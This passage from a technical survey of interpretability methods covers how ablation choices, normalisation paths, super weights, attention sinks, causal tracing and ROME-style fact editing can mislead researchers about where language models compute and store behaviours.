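Removing the two groups of heads separately has sizeable effects in opposite directions. A researcher who set all 14 heads to zero and looked only at the score would miss this and conclude that the heads contribute nothing. Under zero ablation, the sum of the two effects was within 0.09 of the joint effect in all six combinations of model and task. The sum would probably not have matched the joint effect so closely if the rest of the network had compensated heavily for one group.

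To expose cancellation, researchers therefore have to sort components by the sign of their effects and remove each group separately, using different prompts for the sorting and the test. Ranking components by effect size isn't enough. When Wang took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting, the lists for the comparison rules contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers, and the lists for divisibility contained 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

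Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were barely better than chance to begin with and the labels may not have been equally common. If the numbers were drawn evenly from 0 to 7 and the four comparison rules were equally likely, always giving the more common label would score about 61%. Removing the cancellers could therefore have raised accuracy to 61.4% just by pushing the model towards that label. Wang's method of sorting the heads is less open to this objection, because a head that always favours one label would not respond to a change of rule.

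When Wang zeroed the same six heads in the 410M model on the antonym task, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56, so the group supported the right answer there. Removing the group raised the right answer's logit when the model was naming capital cities. The six include the three cancellers for the divisibility rules, but removing only those three had no clear effect on antonyms. The support must therefore come mainly from the other three heads or from how the six work together. Wang measured only the right answer's logit, not its lead over other words, so some of the fall could come from general damage. Still, whether a head supports or opposes the right answer on one task is not a safe guide to its role on another, so the cancellers are not simply defective heads.

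### Paths that disappear with the component

Ablation can also overstate a component's contribution if removing the component closes a path that carries information from elsewhere. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026), also a single-author preprint, shows this in convolutional networks, an older architecture in which each layer reads a fixed window of its input. The networks received genetic sequences 4,096 positions long and labelled each position by which of two populations it came from. The first block of layers covered 9 positions, and all nine blocks together covered 2,049. One would expect the later blocks to matter because they give the network access to more distant positions.

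But each block also contained normalisation layers. These computed

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at position $t$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence. Every position affects $\mu$, so it also affects the output at every other position, however narrow the window. Each distant position has only about 0.003% as much influence as the position itself, which makes the path easy to overlook. Together, though, the other positions matter as much as $x_t$ does. Adding the same amount to every activation raises $\mu$ by that amount and leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so their combined influence must exactly offset that of $x_t$.

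The mean roughly indicates how much of the sequence belongs to each population. If labels come in long runs, this is nearly all the network needs. On artificial data, Tian calculated that the best possible accuracy was about 54.8% for a predictor limited to 9 positions and 97.6% for one that used the whole sequence. A network with only the first block scored 96.7%.

Tian then estimated the contribution of the later blocks both by deleting them from a trained network and by training a new network without them. On simulated genomes, deletion lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points and training without the blocks lowered it by 4.2, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1. The new network could learn to get the sequence-wide summary from the normalisation layers it had. The original network had learned to use all of its normalisation layers,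 and deleting the blocks removed most of them.

Retraining usually gives a smaller loss anyway, because a new network can adapt. To separate adaptation from the effect of the path, Tian repeated the comparison at one level of difficulty with normalisation that used each position's own values:

| Mean and standard deviation taken over | Accuracy lost by deletion | Accuracy lost after retraining | Ratio |
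|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| The whole sequence | 41.0 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 |

Deletion looks equally damaging in both rows. Researchers can detect the error by retraining with the path closed and checking whether the two estimates then agree. The size of the error is less certain, because Tian trained three networks per condition and the figure of 16.1 comes from dividing by a very small loss. The effect also nearly disappears when labels change about ten times per sequence.

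The figure of 35.1 points correctly measures the effect of deleting those blocks, which the trained network did need, but not how much the network gains from a wider window or how well the task can be done without the blocks. Tian accepts that ablation and retraining measure different things. Retraining can't simply replace ablation, because interpretability researchers usually want to explain a particular trained model, and a retrained one may solve the task in another way.

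This path doesn't exist in an ordinary transformer, whose normalisation uses only the values at a single token's position. But removing a large unit from a language model can remove more than the researcher means to test. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 6 of the 24 layers use standard attention and the other 18 use a cheaper substitute. Skipping a layer also removes its MLP block. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from about 48% to 21.0% without the six attention layers, but it fell to 20.6% without six random layers, so the first result is little evidence about attention in particular.

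An average over random controls can also mislead if one extreme result dominates it. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity to 625, compared with an average of 41,154 for five random sets of six layers. A single set that included the first layer accounts for almost all of that average. The other four sets averaged about 350, so removing the attention layers was more harmful than removing those sets was on average.

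### The replacement value

An ablated component still has an output, because the researcher has to put something in its place. Ahmad and colleagues compare the usual choices on a common scale, which they call the dose. Suppose a neuron has the value $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matching false one. If a researcher replaces $a$ with $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

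A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Imagine a dataset with just two pairs of statements. The neuron's values are 3 and 1 on the first pair, and 3.2 and 2.8 on the second. For the true statements, the doses are:

| Replacement | Value | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
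| Zero | 0 | −2 | −15 |
| Mean of all four values | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Resampled from the first false statement | 1 | −1 | −10 |

None of these replacements removes exactly the signal about truth. Mean ablation leaves half of it in the first pair and reverses it in the second. Zero ablation pushes both pairs well past the value for the opposite answer, which would make the neuron look too important if the rest of the model responded in proportion. The scale works only for behaviours with matched pairs and a known contrast, but for those it lets researchers choose a dose of 0 for each pair instead of leaving the dose to chance.

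Zero ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because it tends to shorten the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. They recommend either freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation.

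Mean ablation usually keeps the output closer to its normal range, but it preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common. Resample ablation uses real outputs of the component, but these may carry misleading information. For example, a name mover's output from another prompt could promote the wrong name, so the measured loss would include the effect of adding a wrong signal as well as removing the right one. McGrath and colleagues drew on 15 alternative prompts and found that results varied considerably between individual replacements.

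In Wang's tests of the 1B model on the divisibility rules, setting the writers to zero reduced accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while setting them to their means raised it to 63.4%. The score fell in both cases, by 0.99 with zeros and 0.40 with means. The two replacements may have pushed the model towards different labels. If the numbers and rules were drawn evenly, always answering "divisible" would be right about 29% of the time, and always answering "not divisible" about 71%. Repeating an ablation with several replacement values exposes this kind of problem. If the effect changes sign, the result can't be attributed to the loss of the component alone.

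Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the replacement by calculation. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss with } Z=c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of the intact model}\big].$$

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a smaller increase in loss than $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, which is the minimum over all constants $c$. Resampling can't either if the replacement is independent of the input, because an average over many values of $c$ can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson report that circuits found using the optimal constant are smaller and have lower loss than those found with earlier ablation methods.

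Replacing a component's output with the best constant avoids the harm a badly chosen constant would cause, so it protects against overstating the component's importance. It can still understate that importance, because the constant may itself improve the model's predictions, for instance by favouring a common answer. A backup head later in the model can also compensate for the loss, as it can after any other ablation.

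## How one element controls effects far from it

Even when an ablation correctly measures a component's importance, the damage may appear in a process the component isn't directly part of. Gregory (1961), in *The brain as an engineering problem*, used a radio to illustrate this for psychologists who studied brain damage. Removing any one of several resistors, in different parts of the set, may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean their function is to suppress howling. A resistor might, for example, hold one stage of the amplifier at the right voltage. Without it, the stage may repeatedly amplify its own output until the loudspeaker howls.

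If removing a resistor makes a radio howl, that does not show that the resistor's function is to prevent howling. The howl shows how the remaining parts behave without the resistor, and the intact radio may contain no howl to suppress. Similarly, if removing a part stops an effect, that does not show that the part produces the effect. Unplugging the radio stops the music, for example, even though the power cable has no influence on which tune is playing.

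### Damage at a distance in the brain

In the late nineteenth century, many neurologists used patients' symptoms to infer the "seat" of a mental function. *One hundred years of neuropsychology* recounts that Carl Wernicke placed the sound images of words in one area of the left hemisphere and the motor images for speaking them in another. Damage to each area caused a different form of aphasia, a disorder of language. But Wernicke also predicted conduction aphasia, in which both areas survive but the fibres between them are damaged.

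Jules Dejerine described another such disconnection in 1892. His patient could write but not read. One part of the lesion blocked sight in the right half of the visual field. Another part damaged the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, so visual information from the right hemisphere could not reach the language areas in the left. Dejerine concluded that the speech area had lost its visual input. A researcher who knew only the site of the damage and the symptom might have mistaken those fibres for a reading centre.

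Brain lesions often disconnect areas as well as disabling them. Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev (2020), in *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour*, used 1,333 stroke lesions to study these disconnections and mapped 590 functions onto the brain's connecting fibres. They found that disconnections follow highly stereotyped patterns, which help to define the functional territories. In a transformer, researchers can use path patching to alter one chosen route at a time, which neurologists can't do with strokes.

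The neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the word "diaschisis" for a different remote effect, the loss of function in a region that is intact but connected to a damaged one. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, he discussed the idea in 1897, adopted the term in 1902 and revised his account until 1914. After a less severe lesion, the lost function could return as the diaschisis wore off. An examination soon after the injury could therefore overstate how much the damaged tissue itself had contributed to that function. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* warns that the term covers effects at several levels, including reduced blood flow, and that these may not share a mechanism.

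A language model with fixed weights doesn't recover from an ablation over time. The remote effects occur within a single run and return in every repeat, so waiting can't separate them from the loss of the component itself. The researcher has to trace the route from the component to the damage. Three kinds of route are fairly well understood in transformers: a component can redirect another component's attention, change the scale of the output, or maintain a condition that many later components depend on.

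### Steering another component's attention

In the John-and-Mary circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer by steering the attention of the name movers. A simplified version has one inhibition head and one copying head. The inhibition head writes nothing that favours either name, but it shifts the copying head's attention from an equal split between "Mary" and "John" to 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John".

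If copying adds 10 logits to a name per unit of attention, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is

$$10(0.5) - 10(0.5) = 0$$

without the inhibition head, and

$$10(0.9) - 10(0.1) = 8$$

with it. Removing the inhibition head costs 8 logits, so its total effect has a size of 8, although its direct effect is 0.

The inhibition head produces this change by altering the copying head's query. A query gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function makes each attention weight proportional to the exponential of its score. To get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1, the score for "Mary" must exceed the score for "John" by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the gap is $s$, the logit difference is

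$$10\,\frac{e^s-1}{e^s+1}.$$

Suppose a researcher multiplies the inhibition head's output by different amounts, and the gap changes in proportion:

| Inhibition output multiplied by | Gap in attention scores | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −8.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
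| 2 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.8 |

Halving the output removes only 3 of the 8 logits, and doubling it adds less than 2, because attention can't go above 1. Testing a strong signal with a small change would therefore understate how much the model depends on it.

The effect also depends on the later head that receives the signal. If that head lowered the logit of the name it attends to by 10 per unit of attention, the same inhibition signal would lower the logit of "Mary" by 8 relative to that of "John". The inhibition head moves attention away from "John", and the later head determines how that changes the answer. Describing the inhibition head as "promoting Mary" would therefore be wrong, even if it always had that effect in the intact model.

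A researcher can check this route by removing the inhibition head while holding the copying head's attention weights at their normal values. In the simplified circuit, holding them there eliminates the whole loss. In a real model, any loss that remains must come from another route, such as the content that the copying head moves or the attention of other heads.

### Setting a scale

A neuron can also change every logit at once without favouring any token. It does this through $\sigma(x)$, the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream $x$. Leaving out the constants that normalisation also applies,

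$$\text{logits} = \frac{x\,W_U}{\sigma(x)}.$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps some directions in the residual stream to almost zero. A neuron that writes in one of these directions adds almost nothing to the numerator, but it can increase the stream's norm and therefore the scale in the denominator.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2. If we ignore the other tokens, the leader has a probability of 88%. A neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that $W_U$ ignores. The stream's length doubles, because $\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}$ is about 20. The logits fall to 2 and 1, so the model still predicts the same token, but with a probability of 73%.

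Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Entropy is a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens. To identify the neurons, they calculated how much of each neuron's output lay in the directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. If $w_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes and the columns of $V_0$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, this share is

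$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^T w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert}.$$

A neuron with $\rho_i = 1$ would affect the logits only through the normalisation scale. The neurons with the highest $\rho_i$ also had the largest effects through normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found a distinct group of these neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B as well as in GPT-2 Small, so the mechanism isn't limited to one model family.

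Common scores can miss an entropy neuron. Removing one doesn't change accuracy, because the top token stays the same. A direct-effect calculation that treats the scale as a constant gives a value close to zero. The average logit difference may also miss the effect. In the example, removing the neuron changes the logit difference from 1 to 2 if the top token is right, and from −1 to −2 if it is wrong. Over a dataset with equal numbers of both, the average would not change, even though the model had become more confident on every prompt.

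Token frequency neurons change confidence more directly, by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that the more uncertain Pythia-410M was, the closer its predictions came to the overall frequencies of tokens. So if an ablation makes common words more probable, it may have made the model more uncertain in general.

### Holding up a shared condition

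In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, which they called a "super weight", could ruin a model with billions of weights. It is in an early MLP block, in the matrix that turns the block's neuron activity into a vector for the residual stream. Each weight in this matrix connects one neuron to one dimension of the stream.

A single neuron can write a value to the residual stream that persists through many layers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 320 at the first token, and a weight of 2 connects it to one dimension of the stream. The neuron adds 640 to that dimension. If the other entries in the stream are around 1, later blocks will barely change the total unless one of them writes something equally large.

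*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such values in many models and calls them massive activations. Some were about 100,000 times as large as other activations. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared in only two dimensions of the stream, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values were nearly the same for every text, so they can't carry much information about a particular text, but the models could not function without them.

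Normalisation helps to explain how one value can influence so many later components. Each later block divides the stream by its scale before reading it. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, with one entry of 640 and the rest around 1, its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{640^2 + 4095}{4096}} \approx 10.$$

After division, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.1, so a later head receives almost the same input at this token for every text. The head's learned matrices turn that input into a nearly constant key and value.

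Heads can use such a token as an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention although its content is of little use for the prediction. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. If the head puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, only 0.05 is left for the rest of the text, and the head writes mostly a constant vector. Head 4.10, which all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share, seems to use the first position in this way.

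Now suppose the sink stops attracting attention. The softmax spreads the head's whole attention over the remaining tokens in the same proportions as before, so each weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.05} = 20.$$

A head that had been nearly inactive now writes twenty times as much from the rest of the text. If many heads in many layers do this, the model may fail for much the same reason as Gregory's radio. The failing parts are intact but have lost a condition that limited their output. This plausibly explains how losing one early weight could damage a model, although the calculation assumes that the sink disappears completely.

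Yu and colleagues also found that removing the super weight made common words such as "the" much more probable in the model's output, and they described the weight's net effect as suppressing these words. That is an accurate description of the change, but inferring that the weight's function is to suppress common words would repeat the mistake about the resistor and the howl. A damaged model may favour common words because it has lost the information it needs to predict anything more specific.

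### How well the findings hold up

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose by orders of magnitude in all five: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. These are the results for the two OLMo models, where ARC-Easy is the easier part of the school science test:

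| Model | Rise in perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3,663-fold | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | about 4,400-fold (9.59 to 42,024) | 60.5% (73.3% before) |

The smaller model's accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The larger model kept most of its accuracy, even though its perplexity was nearly as high as that of random guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This is probably because of how the test is scored. ARC-Easy has four fixed answers, and the one with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. If the damage multiplied all four perplexities by 4,000, their ranking would stay the same, so the model would choose the right answer as often as before even though it could no longer write usable text.

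A weight's size does not reliably indicate its importance. The same researchers removed weights selected by magnitude from five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon depends on patterns of unusually large activations, which differ between model families. This fits the multiplication above, because a large weight adds little to the stream if its neuron is inactive. Magnitude alone will therefore not reveal a super weight in every language model, and a search has to look at activations as well.

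Researchers also disagree about how much models depend on massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) compares a broader range of models and reports that suppressing the activations does not always cause a collapse. How much a model depends on them may therefore vary with its architecture and how it learned to use them in training.

If massive activations mainly provide heads with a constant place to attend, a model with a built-in place of this kind should not have to create them. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$ to each attention head. For a query $q$ and $T$ ordinary tokens, leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention weights become

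$$\text{softmax}(q\cdot k_1,\ \ldots,\ q\cdot k_T,\ q\cdot k').$$

The extra key and value are learned during training and don't depend on the text, so a head can attend to them without using any token as a sink. Models trained with them had no massive activations, which supports the explanation that models produce these activations when heads lack such a place to attend. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that the method is ineffective in some other models, so this may not be the only cause.

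The heads that attend to a sink may be unnecessary even where the sink itself is necessary. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes saving computation by pruning, or permanently removing, the parts of a model that attend heavily to the first token. This gave the lowest perplexity of the methods compared in ten of twelve tests, including one tie, across three Gemma-3 models at four pruning ratios each. At a ratio of one sixteenth, perplexity rose from 10.21 to 12.62 in the 4-billion-parameter model, from 10.18 to 14.42 in the 12-billion model and from 7.45 to 9.26 in the 27-billion model. The removed parts seem less important than those other methods select, but these increases of 24% to 42% show that they still contribute something. Every pruning method severely damaged the models at ratios above one quarter.

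### Enabling a behaviour and determining its content

A component enables a behaviour if the behaviour requires it to be in a certain state that is the same whichever answer is right. It determines the behaviour's content if replacing its value on one prompt with its value from another changes the answer. A radio's power cable enables the music, while the tuning dial determines which station plays. A massive activation appears mainly to enable behaviour. The inhibition head in the simplified circuit determines content, although it writes neither name. Entropy neurons fit neither description exactly, because they determine the model's confidence but not its choice of token.

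Zero ablation can't distinguish a component that carries information about the text from one that only needs to hold a roughly constant value, because removing either can ruin performance. Replacing the component's output with a constant is more informative. Sun and colleagues found that setting the massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's performance, while fixing them at their average values left it practically unchanged. The model needed the large values, but not the slight differences in them between texts. Optimal ablation, which uses the best constant replacement, would assign these activations almost no importance. That score would be a good measure of the information they carry about a particular text, but it would greatly understate the effect of removing them.

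Changing a component's output by degrees can show what it controls. In the simplified circuit, weakening the inhibition signal gradually removes the preference for "Mary", and reversing it produces an equally strong preference for "John". The real S-inhibition heads also help to determine which name the model gives, since reversing their position signal made it favour the wrong one. If a component only enables the task, the model should perform about equally well over some range of changes and then fail, without consistently switching to the other answer. But a flat range isn't enough to identify such a component. Doubling the inhibition signal also makes little difference, because the copying head's attention is already close to its limit.

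In another experiment, researchers remove the component but restore the later state it normally produces. In the simplified circuit, they remove the inhibition head and set the copying head's attention to 0.9 and 0.1. The logit difference returns to 8, so the change in attention accounts for the whole effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from a Llama model and restored the large activation, the model recovered less than half of its lost accuracy. The weight therefore acts partly through this activation, but it also seems to affect the model in other ways.

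Restoring the final residual stream would bring back the right answer after any ablation, because the stream already contains everything the model needs to produce it. A stricter test is to restore a state recorded on an unrelated prompt. If a massive activation from a recipe repairs the model's predictions about a football match, the activation can't be supplying facts about football. If an attention pattern from a prompt with the names in the opposite order makes the model output the wrong name, the pattern carries information that determines the answer.

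Tests on unrelated tasks show how far a component's influence extends. Removing a super weight can ruin performance on science questions, but it also raises perplexity on ordinary text, so calling it a science weight would be misleading. Widespread damage doesn't prove that a component only enables behaviour, though. Mover heads can determine the answer in several tasks because each task requires copying. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the attention heads and MLP blocks but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani found. The model needs many of these blocks for nearly everything, but they probably also carry information that changes from prompt to prompt, since mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

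## Why the place where a behaviour is found may not be the place to change it

Even if a few MLP blocks carry the information that decides an answer, they may not be the best place to change it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The best-known method for locating a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

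Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of denoising patch. Instead of a second prompt, it uses a damaged version of the first:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every hidden state, which is the residual stream at one token after one layer. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
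3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state and let everything after it recompute.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns each time.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states at the end of the prompt recovered much of that loss, as expected. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15, far from the output, also recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

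MLP blocks seemed to be responsible, since restoring their outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the later MLP blocks at that token at their noisy values, restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect, so those states had been working through the MLP blocks above them. The researchers proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add remembered facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt.

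### Rewriting the fact with ROME

To test this proposal, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP block, which turns the block's neuron activity $k$ into its output $Wk$. ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

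1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activity at the subject's last token over 50 texts with random openings.
2. Find the value $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the whole model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

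The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any key $k$, the output therefore changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}k}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}.$$

When $k=k_*$, the fraction is 1 and the block outputs exactly $v_*$. If the fraction for another landmark is 0.05, the block's output for that landmark moves by 5% of the full change.

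ROME worked well when Meng and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements from their CounterFact dataset. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

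Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this to confirm that they knew where the model stored facts. But the match was between averages over many facts, so it didn't show that a fact which traces to layer 20 is easier to edit at layer 20. They had also conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 would not show that the original fact had been stored there.

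### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison separately for each fact. It used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits. Some traced to layers 1 to 3 and others to layers 16 to 20.

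For each fact and layer, the researchers calculated the share of the lost probability that tracing restored. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect. They then used ROME to insert a false answer and computed a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

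The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to rewrite there.

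Hase and colleagues then combined the layers and calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

These percentages make tracing look worse than they should because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

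Perhaps inserting a falsehood simply has little to do with where the truth is. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely. They ran every task with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the variance explained by the choice of layer, across the four methods:

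| Task | Aim for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
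| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing is almost identical to tracing, with the same noisy input and target answer. Even so, the best result was an increase from 63.4% to 66.6%. The result for erasure is more surprising, since deleting a fact would seem to depend on finding it. Still, the work covers only two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and only short English statements of fact.

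### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what the others supply.

Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 20 together add 5 logits to "Seattle". A researcher edits layer 6 so that its output eventually adds 12 logits to "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 7 logits, although the weights that raise "Seattle" are unchanged. An edit in an early layer could also change the input to layers 16 to 20, so that they retrieve something about Paris instead. An edit after layer 20 can't do that, but it can outweigh what those layers add.

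ROME's design makes this kind of override likely. The search for $v_*$ accounts for the rest of the network, so it can find a vector strong enough to override "Seattle", whichever layers supply that answer. The formula then replaces $Wk_*$ with $v_*$, even if $Wk_*$ contained nothing about a city.

Tracing and editing also act on different things. Tracing restores a hidden state, which brings back everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, while ROME changes the weights of one block. So a fact can be present in the stream at a layer whose own weights add nothing to it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing may still be right about where the stream carries a fact, even though it is a poor guide to where an edit will work. They leave open why ROME works at almost any layer, given that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that the layer where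 new information enters should matter.

### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers often edit selected components and, if the behaviour changes as expected, treat this as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

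The starting point was an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each selected head's output the average difference between that head's activations on true and false answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, this made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same procedure worked much less well on random sets of 16 heads, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

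But the edit and the choice of heads came from the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction calculated for that head may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location, training it to make true answers more probable than false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as the full training, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

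The single-head edits were not fully confined to one head. Each edit adds a vector through the chosen head, but as Wang and Veitch describe it, the learned function that scales the vector could depend on activations from all 32 heads in the layer. The other 19 heads fell short, so location still mattered to some extent. The study also covers only one model and one property. The original inference is still unsupported, though, because optimised edits at the selected heads had no clear advantage over those at random heads. An edit supports a claim about location only if it works better there than equally well-optimised edits of the same size elsewhere.

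### Choosing where to remove knowledge

An override may be enough to correct an answer, but not to remove private or dangerous information. If the old weights still hold the information, a different question or a little retraining may bring it back. The choice of components seems to matter more for unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, than for correcting an answer.

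*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLP blocks first add the athlete's sport to the representation of the name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that methods that measure only effects on the output, such as causal tracing, mostly find the extraction stage. Editing that stage would leave the sport available to any other component that can extract it.

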